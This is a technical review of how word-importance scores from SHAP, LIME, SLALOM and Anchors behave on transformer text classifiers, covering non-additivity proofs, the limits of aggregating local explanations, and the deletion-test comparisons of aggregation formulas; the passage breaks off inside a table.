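Adding up the scores of a word's pieces and averaging the results over many texts would be exact if the classifier were additive. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain assumptions a transformer cannot be additive. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a SHAP score of zero in every row of a dataset and still change the model's output on that data. So a word at the bottom of a global ranking may still affect the model's output.

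### Averages do not grow like sums

For a text $t$ with pieces $t_1,\dots,t_n$, an additive model computes

$$F(t) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

where $F$ is the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. Each further "perfect" in a review must raise $F$ by the same amount.

Self-attention takes averages instead. In a network with one layer, the output depends on only two things: the embedding $h$ at the position where the classifier reads off its answer, and the attention output at that position. In symbols,

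$$F(t) = g\Bigl(h,\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j u_j\Bigr), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j = 1$$

where $u_j$ is a vector that the layer computes from piece $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention that piece $j$ receives, and $g$ stands for all the later steps.

In a text that consists of "perfect" repeated $k$ times, every $u_j$ is the same vector $u$, and every piece receives the same share, $1/k$. The attention output is therefore $k \cdot \tfrac{1}{k} \cdot u = u$ for every $k$. The embedding $h$ doesn't depend on $k$ either, so the network gives one "perfect" and twenty of them the same log odds. An additive model can match this only if the weight of "perfect" is zero.

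Leemann and colleagues extend the argument to additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position, and to networks with many layers. If all the vectors entering a layer are identical and don't depend on $k$, the same is true of the vectors leaving it, so the argument applies to each layer in turn. The only additive functions it doesn't rule out are constants and functions of the first piece alone.

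### What the proof leaves out

To simplify, the proof omits the position vectors that BERT adds to its embeddings and treats the classification token as an ordinary piece. A text can therefore consist only of copies of "perfect". But every actual BERT input starts with the classification token. If that token spreads its attention evenly over itself and $k$ copies of "perfect", its own share is $1/(k+1)$, which depends on $k$, so the network has access to the length of the text.

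An additive output is then possible in principle. Attention spread evenly over $n$ words and the classification token yields the average $\tfrac{1}{n+1}\sum_i w(t_i)$, and dividing it by the classification token's share, $\tfrac{1}{n+1}$, gives the sum. The later layers would have to do this division, which they can't do for texts of unlimited length because the attention output is bounded while the sum can grow without limit. But BERT reads at most 512 word pieces, and a large enough network can do the division over that limited range, so the theorem doesn't rule out an additive BERT.

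*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) supports this by pointing out that without position vectors, a transformer gives the same output for a text and for the same text written twice, so it can't count words. The paper adds that a simple mark on the last position removes this obstacle.

Leemann and colleagues argue that the omission matters little in practice, because to recover a sum the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and there are far more texts than a network of BERT's size can store. This overstates the difficulty, because the division involves only two numbers however many texts there are. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a closely related step, turning a share of attention back into a count, needs a hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text. BERT's hidden layers have 3,072 units, so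 it might be able to handle texts of a few hundred tokens.

Learning to do it is harder, because the network would have to turn unequal changes in the classification token's share into equal steps in the output. Going from one "perfect" to two lowers the share from 1/2 to 1/3, but going from 30 to 31 lowers it only from 0.0323 to 0.0313. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a related result for networks that do have position information. If the influence of position fades to nothing with distance, repeating the last piece once more changes the final representation less and less as the text grows. BERT's position vectors don't fade this way, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

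### The ten-word test

To test what transformers learn, Leemann and colleagues also trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on artificial texts whose true log odds are additive. The vocabulary has ten words. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" have weights of zero. "Good", "best" and "perfect" have weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5, and "ok", "bad" and "worst" have −0.6, −1.0 and −1.5. The texts average 15 words, and each text's label is drawn at random, with probabilities set by the sum of its word weights.

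After training, the researchers gave the models texts that contained only the word "perfect", repeated more and more times. An ordinary fully connected network followed the rising line fairly well. The transformers gave nearly constant outputs, even with extra layers. These were standard models with position vectors and classification tokens, so the flat output did not result from the proof's simplifications.

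SHAP scores then differ from the true weights. Suppose the output is about 2.5 for any number of "perfect"s and zero for an empty text. SHAP scores add up to the difference between these outputs, so $k$ copies share 2.5 equally. One copy gets 2.5, two get 1.25 each, and ten get 0.25 each, while the true weight is always 1.5. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern in BERT and GPT-2, with scores too high in short texts and too low in long ones. This matters most to analysts who use a classifier to learn about the data, because the scores may describe the model correctly and still give the wrong weights for the process that produced the labels.

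Texts of repeated "perfect"s are an extreme test, though. Only one word in 20 of the training data is "perfect", so the models had almost never seen a text of five "perfect"s and nothing else. The results were milder when the researchers ran the trained models on 10,000 new texts of the same kind as the training data and fitted simpler models to the outputs. A linear model fitted to BERT's outputs had a mean squared error of 0.26 when BERT had one layer and 0.45 when it had twelve. The true log odds of such texts have a variance of about 5.6. If BERT's outputs vary about as much, a linear model accounts for more than 90% of the variation.

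The linear model may do so well because most of the texts are similar in length. About four-fifths of them have between 12 and 18 words, so multiplying the average weight by 15 comes close to the sum. Real reviews range from a sentence to several pages, and for them an average and a sum are very different.

A network can also classify well on an additive task without having additive log odds, so high accuracy is no evidence that its log odds are additive. When $b$ is zero, a sum of weights is positive exactly when their average is positive. A network that computes the average will therefore always choose the more likely class, and only its confidence will be wrong. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that transformers can decide any condition built from polynomial inequalities in the word counts.

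### Two numbers for each piece

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each piece a value $v$, which is the log odds of a text containing only that piece, and an importance $s$, which determines how much the piece counts when others are present:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

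Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, while "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2. In a text containing only these two words, "the" has a weight of $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$ and "awful" has a weight of 0.88. The log odds are $0.12 \times 1 + 0.88 \times (-3) = -2.52$. By itself, "the" would give a positive prediction, but next to "awful" it has little effect. The researchers found such words, including "the", in real film reviews.

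The two numbers can be worked out from a model's outputs. Texts with a single piece give the values. For two pieces $a$ and $b$ with different values, one text containing both gives the difference in importance:

$$s(a)-s(b) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{F(ab)-F(b)}{F(a)-F(b)}$$

With "awful" as $a$ and "the" as $b$, $q$ is $(-2.52-1)/(-3-1) = 0.88$, and the difference is 2. Only differences can be recovered, because adding the same number to every importance leaves the weights unchanged. Leemann and colleagues therefore fix the sum of the importances at a constant such as zero.

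The outputs of a trained four-layer BERT show how SLALOM can fit better than an additive model. The log odds were 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model with a separate weight for each position can match all four, but only if "perfect" in second place adds nothing. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", whereas BERT gave 0.0. SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05, the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

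SLALOM also leads to its own merging rule. Let a word $w$ consist of several pieces, and define

$$S_w = \log\sum_{i\in w} e^{s_i}, \qquad V_w = \frac{\sum_{i\in w} e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_{i\in w} e^{s_i}}$$

Together, the pieces then contribute $e^{S_w}$ to the denominator of the formula for $F$ and $e^{S_w}V_w$ to the numerator. Replacing them with one unit with importance $S_w$ and value $V_w$ therefore leaves the output unchanged in every text that contains the word.

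For example, if the pieces of "ailments" have values of −1.0, 0.2 and −0.4 and importances of 1.0, 0 and 0.5, the word's importance is $\log(2.72+1+1.65) = 1.68$ and its value is $(-2.72+0.20-0.66)/5.37 = -0.59$. The combined value is a weighted mean, so extra pieces don't inflate it. The combined importance is at least as high as the highest importance among the pieces, and it rises with the number of pieces. With three equally important pieces, it is higher than the importance of each piece by $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

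To rank words, an analyst still has to combine the two numbers into one score. Leemann and colleagues start from $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, the rate at which the output changes as a piece is gradually removed. Summing these rates over a word's pieces gives $\alpha_w(V_w - F)$, where $\alpha_w$ is the word's total weight, so summing is the correct way to merge the pieces' scores here.

They then simplify the score to $e^{s_i}v_i$, which they describe as proportional to the rate, but that is true only if $F$ is zero. In the text with "the" and "awful", the rates are 0.42 and −0.42, but the simplified scores are 1 and −22. The simplified scores are still useful for dividing the output among the words, since they add up to $F$ once divided by the common denominator, but they don't measure how sensitive the output is to each word.

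A more basic limit is that SLALOM can't represent two negative words that are positive together, as in "not bad", because its weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. Likewise, a word's value must lie between those of its pieces, even if BERT recognises only the whole word. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. The only kind of interaction it allows for is competition for attention, but BERT can learn others.

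### Better predictions, similar rankings

Leemann and colleagues compared SLALOM with other methods by deleting up to ten random pieces from a text and using each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. LIME, SHAP and the other additive methods had higher errors than LRP, and their errors were similar to one another.

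Part of this advantage may come from how SLALOM was fitted. SLALOM-fidel, the best-performing version, learns from copies of the text with up to five pieces deleted, which resemble the test cases. LIME's standard procedure deletes half of the words on average. Fitting a linear model to the same copies SLALOM-fidel uses would show how much of the advantage is due to SLALOM's formula.

The advantage disappears in deletion tests. The table shows average scores for BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2; higher scores are better. SLALOM-eff is a faster version of SLALOM that learns from random pairs of pieces.

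| Method | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |

SLALOM matches SHAP on film reviews but does worse on restaurant reviews, where the SLALOM version designed for accurate predictions also does worse than the faster one. Ranking words requires finding the most influential ones, which is a different task from predicting the size of a change. The non-additivity of transformers is therefore a weak reason to give up SHAP for someone who only wants to rank the words in a text by influence.

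Speed may be a better reason to choose SLALOM-eff over SHAP. With 5,000 samples per text, SLALOM-eff took about 2 seconds and SHAP about 12. At that rate, 10,000 documents would take under 6 hours with SLALOM-eff and 32 hours with SHAP.

SLALOM can also avoid averaging, because an analyst can fit one value and one importance per token to a whole collection of texts. In a small case study, Leemann and colleagues computed scores for the roughly 1,200 tokens in 15 film reviews and examined those with high importance. BERT treated several fairly neutral words as strongly negative, including "somehow", "probably", "maybe" and "surprised". With four small edits, some of which added such words, they changed the classification of a positive review to negative while leaving its content essentially unchanged. This is direct evidence that the scores reflect the model's actual behavior, though it comes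 from a single review.

### Is it enough to be additive near one text?

Users of LIME and SHAP have a reasonable reply to the theorem. They use a sum only to approximate the model on slightly altered copies of one text, which doesn't require the model to be additive everywhere, just as a straight line can approximate a curve near one point.

There is mathematical support for this. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, prove that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and decision trees. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, do the same kind of analysis for a classifier with one layer of self-attention, including position vectors. For long texts without repeated words, they show that a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to

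$$\alpha_t\, y_t - \alpha^{0}_t\, y^{0}_t$$

averaged over the attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention that the word receives and $y_t$ is its effect on the output per unit of attention. The second term is the same product for the unknown-word token that LIME puts in the word's place. In a 99-word review, LIME's actual scores were close to the formula's predictions, even though some words occurred more than once.

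So a network that isn't additive can still have sensible local scores. But the reply is weaker for a global ranking, because the attention $\alpha_t$ in the formula is a share that depends on every other word in the text. The same word can have a different slope in each text, and a global ranking averages those slopes.

To see the problem, suppose that SLALOM describes a classifier exactly, that all words have the same importance, and that SHAP replaces absent words with a mask of equal importance and zero value. For any masked copy of a text with $n$ words, the output is then the sum of the remaining words' values divided by $n$. This function is additive, so the local explanation is exact, and each word's score is its value divided by $n$. If "perfect" has a value of 2.5, its score is 0.25 in a 10-word review and 0.025 in a 100-word review.

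Now suppose that "perfect" occurs only in 100-word reviews, and that "fun", with a value of 1, occurs only in 10-word reviews. "Fun" scores 0.1 in each and ranks above "perfect", although "perfect" has the stronger effect in any given text. The individual scores are correct, but the ranking mixes a word's effect with the length of the texts it appears in.

If the explanation method deletes words instead of masking them, even the sign of a word's score can vary with the words around it. If "good" has a value of 1, it lowers the log odds from 2.5 to 1.75 next to "perfect" but raises them from −2.6 to −0.8 next to "worst".

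The size of this effect on rankings for BERT depends on how closely BERT resembles an average on real texts, which the theorem doesn't establish. An analyst can check for the effect by comparing a word's scores in short and long texts before averaging them.

### A score of zero on all the data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ask whether the features at the bottom of a ranking by mean absolute SHAP score are safe to ignore. Their result covers any model with numerical features. They study the most widely used version of SHAP, which replaces an absent feature's value with the value from another randomly chosen row of the data and averages the model's output over many such replacements.

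Replacing features one at a time creates combinations that may not exist in the data. In the main example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the data have two features and all the points lie on a ring. Combining the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another often gives a point in the hole or outside the ring. The model's outputs there don't affect its predictions for real data, but they enter the SHAP scores. The researchers chose those outputs so that the first feature's score is exactly zero everywhere on the ring, even though the model's output on the ring depends on that feature.

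A small example with two-word texts works the same way. Four texts appear equally often in the data: "great film", "awful film", "the cast" and "the plot". The features are the first word and the second word. The model's outputs, invented for this example, are as follows.

| First word | film | cast | plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| awful | −1 | 3 | 3 |

The model uses the first word to tell "great film" from "awful film". SHAP scores "great" in "great film" by averaging the change it makes to the output over both orders of adding the words. If "great" comes first, the second word is "film" half the time and "cast" or "plot" otherwise, so the average output is $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-3) = -1$. The average over the data is 0, so "great" changes the output by −1. If "film" comes first, the average output over random first words is 0, and adding "great"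 raises it to 1. The two changes average to a score of zero. The same happens in "awful film" with the signs reversed, and both changes are zero in "the cast" and "the plot". The first word therefore has a mean absolute score of zero.

Conversely, a word can rank high because of combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose the model outputs 0 for both "great film" and "awful film", but before "cast" or "plot", "great" gives 4 and "awful" gives −4. The first word then makes no difference to any text in the data, but "great" still scores 1 in "great film".

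Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, which works here because SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid, required the first feature's score to be zero in every cell that contains data, and maximised the difference between two outputs that should be equal if the feature didn't matter. A three-by-three grid with data in only four cells was enough to produce an example.

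No training procedure is designed to produce such outputs, so an exact zero is unlikely to occur by accident, but someone could arrange one on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention earlier work that exploited the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair. This should worry auditors who check a ranking for terms the model should not rely on.

Partial cancellation can occur without anyone intending to mislead, and it can also affect text explanations that mask words. Take "This movie is not bad" again, with different numbers. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.5 when both "not" and "bad" are masked, 0.1 with "not" alone, 0.5 with "bad" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "not" changes the output by −0.4 when "bad" is masked and by +0.4 when "bad" is present, so its SHAP score is zero. Yet masking "not" in the full sentence lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

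### When a feature is safe to discard

The remedy is to also compute scores for the artificial combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of all combinations in which each feature takes some value that it has in the data. For the two-word texts, these are all nine cells of the table. They prove that a feature's SHAP score is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model's output there doesn't depend on the feature. The extended support includes the real data, so such a feature is safe to discard.

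The proof writes the SHAP score of feature $i$ as $A_i f - B_i f$, where $A_i f$ averages the terms in which the feature is present and $B_i f$ averages those in which it is absent. $B_i f$ can't depend on feature $i$. If the score is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$, so $A_i f$ can't depend on the feature either. The hard step is to show that $A_i$ is invertible and that applying its inverse to a function that doesn't depend on feature $i$ gives another function that doesn't depend on it. Therefore $f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$. The proof only works on the extended support, because the averages in $A_i$ use outputs from all of it.

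Scores in practice are small but rarely zero, so the paper also has a version for small averages. Let the model's output lie between 0 and 1, let $d$ be the number of features, and let $\epsilon$ be the feature's mean absolute SHAP score over the extended distribution, in which each feature varies independently. Then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr] < d^2\epsilon$$

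where the average is also over the extended distribution.

This bound is weak when there are many features. A constant $g = 0.5$ has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound only adds information if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$. That threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features, about 0.000005 for a film review of 232 pieces, and below one billionth for a vocabulary of 30,000. Sampling error alone would usually be larger.

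The algorithm shuffles each column of the data table separately, runs Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table and averages the absolute scores. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns, so the rows become samples from the extended distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for this procedure, with an added term for sampling error. The bound holds whether or not Kernel SHAP approximates the true SHAP scores well.

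In the two-word example, shuffling creates texts such as "great cast" and "great plot", where the first word scores −2, and "awful cast" and "awful plot", where it scores 2. These four texts make up a quarter of the shuffled data, and the first word scores zero in the rest. Its mean absolute score therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, which reveals the hidden dependence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to select features than this one. They aim to make a common practice valid. They also found that scientists who report mean absolute SHAP scores mostly study the top-ranked features and are careful about discarding the rest.

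### What shuffling does to text

Unlike a table of measurements, a collection of texts has no natural columns. One option is to treat each position as a column. Shuffling the values within each column could then turn "not bad at all", "the plot drags badly" and "a great little film" into "the great at badly", "not plot little all" and "a bad drags film". If the texts are split into subword pieces, "##ents" could follow "the", and if they differ in length, the end of one text could land in the middle of another.

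The features in this table are positions, so the theorem could only show that the model can ignore, say, the seventh position, which doesn't help rank words. A table with one column for each vocabulary entry, recording whether each text contains that word, would have the right kind of feature. Shuffling would then move words at random between texts. A bag-of-words classifier can process the result, but BERT also needs each word's position in the sentence, which the table doesn't record.

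Even with a workable set of columns, the guarantee would limit the average error over shuffled texts rather than over real ones. In the two-word example, half of the shuffled texts are real, so the average error on real texts is at most twice the bound. For reviews of a few hundred words, practically no shuffled text is real, so a model could have a tiny average error over shuffled texts and a large error on every real review.

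A word could also score high on shuffled texts without affecting any normal sentence, because BERT's training does little to control its response to strings like "the great at badly". Shuffling suits data in which most combinations of feature values are possible, which is not the case in language.

Masked copies of real texts are closer to how SHAP treats language. If a word's SHAP score is zero in a text and in every copy of it with some of the other words masked, then masking the word never changes the output in any of those copies. The proof uses the decomposition into all-or-nothing functions, which explained the gap between summed and whole-word scores. In the copy where only the word itself remains, its score equals its effect alone, so that effect is zero. In copies with one other word, the score is then half of the interaction between the two words, so that interaction is also zero.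 The same argument applies to copies with progressively more words, up to the full text.

In the altered "not bad" example, the copy with "bad" masked is enough to show the problem, because "not" scores −0.4 there. The number of copies doubles with each additional word, so an analyst would have to sample them. Testing the model with a word deleted takes less computation, if the analyst only wants to know whether the model can do without that word.

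## Deletion tests of the formulas that combine local scores

Researchers also use deletion to choose between aggregation formulas. They build a ranking with each formula, delete the top-ranked words from the texts, and prefer the formula whose ranking lowers the model's predictions most. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, found the simplest formula, the average, to be the best of three on a two-class task, while Mor and colleagues found it the worst of four. The two groups deleted words in different ways, and that difference alone can reverse the formulas' order.

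### Three formulas and their assumptions

Van der Linden and colleagues worked with LIME scores. Let $W_{ij}$ be the score of word $j$ in text $i$, which is zero if the word is absent or LIME left it out of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed the formula

$$I^{\text{LIME}}_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i} |W_{ij}|}$$

because they wanted words that help to explain many texts to score higher. Van der Linden and colleagues identify two assumptions behind it. The first is that a larger score means a larger effect, even when the scores come from different texts. This is doubtful, because the size of a LIME score also depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the prediction it approximates. The second is that words that occur more often matter more. "The" can then rank high by collecting many tiny scores.

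The average drops the second assumption:

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\text{number of texts with } W_{ij} \neq 0}$$

This is the mean absolute score, with one score per text instead of one per occurrence. It assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that is decisive for one topic and irrelevant in texts about nineteen others gets a low average. The denominator can also be too small, because LIME usually limits how many words an explanation contains. If "the" occurs in 400 texts but appears in only three explanations, the formula divides by three.

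The third formula gives less weight to words whose scores are spread over several classes. With $S_c$ for the texts that the model assigns to class $c$, it first computes each class's share of the word's importance and the entropy of those shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$p_{cj} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_c} |W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_{c'}} |W_{ij}|}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \log p_{cj}$$

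It then scales the entropy to run from 0 to 1 across the vocabulary and reduces LIME's formula accordingly:

$$I^{\text{ent}}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I^{\text{LIME}}_j$$

The assumption here is that an important word points to one class.

Suppose a model classifies a dataset of 400 texts, putting 200 in each of two classes. "The" occurs in all of them and scores 0.01 each time. "Refund" occurs in four, all in the same class, and scores 0.5 in each. "Zanzibar" occurs in one and scores 0.6.

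| Word | Sum of scores | LIME's formula | Average | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4.0 | **2.00** | 0.01 | 0 |
| refund | 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.50 | **1.41** |
| Zanzibar | 0.6 | 0.77 | **0.60** | 0.77 |

Each formula puts a different word first. The square root in LIME's formula does not change the ranking, because a larger sum always has a larger square root.

The square root does matter inside the entropy-weighted formula, where it makes the shares more even. If the model assigns one of the four "refund" texts to the other class, the shares become 0.63 and 0.37, instead of the 0.75 and 0.25 that plain sums would give. The weight of "refund" then falls from 1 to 0.05, and its score drops to 0.07. "Zanzibar" now comes first because a word that occurs only once always has an entropy of zero.

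That penalty can apply to a word whose effect never varies, because the formula groups scores by the class the model chose for each text and ignores their sign. If "refund" pushes all four texts toward the complaint class, but one contains enough praise that the model puts it in the other class, the formula counts the word's score in that text as importance for the other class.

### Submodular pick

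Ribeiro and colleagues designed the square-root formula to choose texts, not to rank words. Someone with time to read only $B$ explanations should see a varied set that includes the important words. Their procedure, submodular pick, looks for a set $V$ of at most $B$ texts with high coverage:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some text } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} \neq 0\bigr]\; I^{\text{LIME}}_j$$

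Each word counts once, however many of the chosen texts it helps to explain. Finding the best set of texts is computationally hard, so the procedure adds one text at a time, each time choosing the one that raises coverage most. This guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

Here the square root can change the result, because coverage adds up the importance of different words. For example, one explanation might list only "the", with a total score of 4, and another might list "refund" and "faulty", with totals of 2 and 1. The first explanation is worth more with plain sums (4 against 3), but the second is worth more with square roots (2.41 against 2).

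Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with 100 people per condition. Participants compared six-word explanations of two newsgroup classifiers' predictions on six texts and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when submodular pick had selected the texts than when the texts were chosen at random. In another experiment, people marked words that a classifier should not use. After three rounds, they had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random texts, and the classifiers improved more with submodular pick.

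These results are weak evidence that the formula ranks words well. When the formula is used to choose texts, an inflated score for "the" has little effect, because once one chosen text covers the word, it adds nothing to the value of any other text. In a word ranking, the same inflated score puts "the" at the top.

### The 2019 comparison

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings by adapting a measure for local explanations, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). From each text, they deleted the word that stood highest in the global ranking, then the next highest, and so on up to $K$ words. Let $x_i^k$ be text $i$ after $k$ deletions and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

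$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{global}}(K) = \frac{1}{K+1} \operatorname*{avg}_{i} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl[f(x_i^0) - f(x_i^k)\bigr]$$

If the probability for one text falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after one deletion and to 0.5 after two, that text contributes $(0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 \approx 0.23$ at $K = 2$. An early drop counts again at every later step, so a ranking scores higher if it puts the most influential words first.

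The models were typical of the years before BERT. One was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. It classified 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. The other was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. It sorted about 20,000 posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. Both used embeddings of whole words, so there were no subword scores to merge.

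In both experiments, LIME's formula did only slightly better than deleting random words. The first few deletions, which should have the largest effect, had no more effect than random ones, as would be expected if the first word deleted from most texts was "the" or "and". The other two formulas did clearly better. Of these two, the average did slightly better on the two-class task, and the entropy-weighted formula did better by a larger margin on the twenty-class task.

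Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a single explanation covers both. With twenty classes, an explanation covers only the predicted class, and the low scores that a word gets in texts on other topics pull down its average. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in network type, text length and amount of data, and comparing only two models can't separate these causes.

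The researchers also plotted the top ten words for eight of the newsgroups. LIME's formula selected common words and punctuation marks along with topical words, while the entropy-weighted formula gave distinct topical clusters for every group. The entropy-weighted lists are therefore more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. For example, a faithful ranking for the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" would have to include that word.

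### Aggregating Anchors

Mor and colleagues started from the one-word version of Anchors and counted an occurrence of a word as an anchor if its score reached the threshold. For each class, let $A^+_w$ be the number of occurrences of word $w$ that are anchors and $A^-_w$ the number that are not. LIME's formula becomes $\sqrt{A^+_w}$, and the average becomes $A^+_w/(A^+_w + A^-_w)$.

The count can overrate frequent words. The Anchors algorithm estimates probabilities from samples, so it sometimes accepts an irrelevant word by mistake, and "the" occurs so often that these mistakes add up to a high count. The average can overrate rare words, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible score. The entropy weighting changes little here, because most words are anchors for at most one class.

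Mor and colleagues therefore propose a formula that models the mistakes. It assumes that each anchor is genuine with probability $\alpha$. A genuine anchor comes from a distribution $q$, which is what the analyst wants to know. A false one comes from the same distribution as the words that are not anchors. If $a_w$ is the word's share of all anchors and $b_w$ its share of all other occurrences, then $a_w$ should equal $\alpha q_w + (1-\alpha) b_w$, and solving for $q_w$ gives

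$$q_w = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,a_w - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) b_w$$

The result can be negative, so the researchers add a smoothing step that leaves the order unchanged. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes the score $2a_w - b_w$.

Suppose the texts of one class contain 200 anchors and 5,000 other word occurrences. "The" is an anchor in 10 of its 400 occurrences, "refund" in all four and "Zanzibar" in its only one. Counting anchors puts "the" first. The average gives "refund" and "Zanzibar" the maximum score of 1. The probabilistic formula ranks "refund" first (0.040), "the" second (0.022) and "Zanzibar" third (0.010). With $\alpha = 0.25$, "the" would get −0.034 and come last, so the choice of $\alpha$ determines how strongly the formula corrects for common words.

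The researchers tested the formulas on two sets of tweets, classified by sentiment, and two sets of Amazon reviews, classified as spam or not. They used logistic regression, BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and kept only texts of up to 200 characters because longer ones produced fewer anchors. Their deletion measure takes the top $k$ words for a class and removes every occurrence of them from all the texts that the model assigns to that class:

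$$\mathrm{AOPC}^k = \frac{1}{k+1} \operatorname*{avg}_{d} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl[\hat f(d) - \hat f(d^i)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the probability of the class, and $d^i$ is text $d$ without the first $i$ words on the list. A text that contains none of these words is unchanged.

For DeBERTa, the probabilistic formula's curve was consistently the steepest at the start, and the average did worst. But LIME's formula and the entropy-weighted one performed about as well as the probabilistic formula over the full list of 20 words. BERT and logistic regression showed the same pattern.

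All the same, the lists look quite different. These are the first five words for two of the classes:

| Formula | Toy reviews, not spam | Home reviews, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small | great, love, best, excellent, perfect |
| LIME's formula | not, but, it, the, disappointment | great, love, best, good, and |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar |

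Mor and colleagues argue from such lists that the probabilistic formula is more useful, even though the deletion scores don't show it. In the tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranks 15th for the positive class under LIME's formula but below 750th under the probabilistic one. But for the reviews, six of the top ten words in both columns are the same under the two formulas, and "it" is sixth on the probabilistic list for toy reviews.

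Some of the published lists leave out stop words, which are very common words such as "the". The researchers regard them as uninformative, and skipping them saves time. For toy reviews that aren't spam, the filtered list begins "small", "broke", "disappointed". It lacks "not" and "but", the two highest-ranked words on the full list. Removing stop words is a poor way to deal with noise from "the", because it also removes words that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

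Adding words provides more direct evidence. The researchers wrote short sentences around top-ranked words, added each sentence to every text of the opposite class, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy dropped. They then repeated the test with the top-ranked word left out or replaced by a similar one.

| Dataset | Top-ranked word | Replacement | Drop with the word (%) | Drop without it (%) |
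|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy reviews | disappointed | unsatisfied | 32 | 2 |
| Toy reviews | small | usual | 60 | 8 |
| Toy reviews | classic | board | 52 | 0 |
| Toy reviews | love | animals | 44 | 6 |
| Coronavirus tweets | hand | none | 44 | 2 |
| Coronavirus tweets | support | back | 62 | 1 |
| Coronavirus tweets | crisis | situation | 62 | 2 |
| Coronavirus tweets | crude | none | 57 | 7 |

The sentences with "disappointed" and "unsatisfied" mean nearly the same thing, so the contrast between their results shows that the classifier responds more to the particular word than to the complaint. The altered texts also remain readable, unlike texts with words missing. However, the researchers wrote the sentences by hand and tested only words from the probabilistic ranking. Words from LIME's formula might have done as well, especially since the two lists share many words.

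### Why the two studies disagree about the average

The two deletion measures treat rare words very differently. The 2019 measure deletes the same number of words from every text, so only the order of words within each text matters. A ranking is not penalized for placing thousands of rare words first, because if a text lacks them, the measure deletes its next-ranked word instead. In the measure of Mor and colleagues, a rare word at the top of the list uses up a place and leaves almost every text unchanged.

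The table shows how much this matters in the example with 400 texts. It assumes that deleting a word lowers the predicted probability by exactly the word's score, and that "refund" and "Zanzibar" never occur together. It gives the average drop after one deletion, before dividing by the number of steps.

| Formula | First word | Each text loses its own top word | All texts lose the first word on the list |
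|---|---|---|---|
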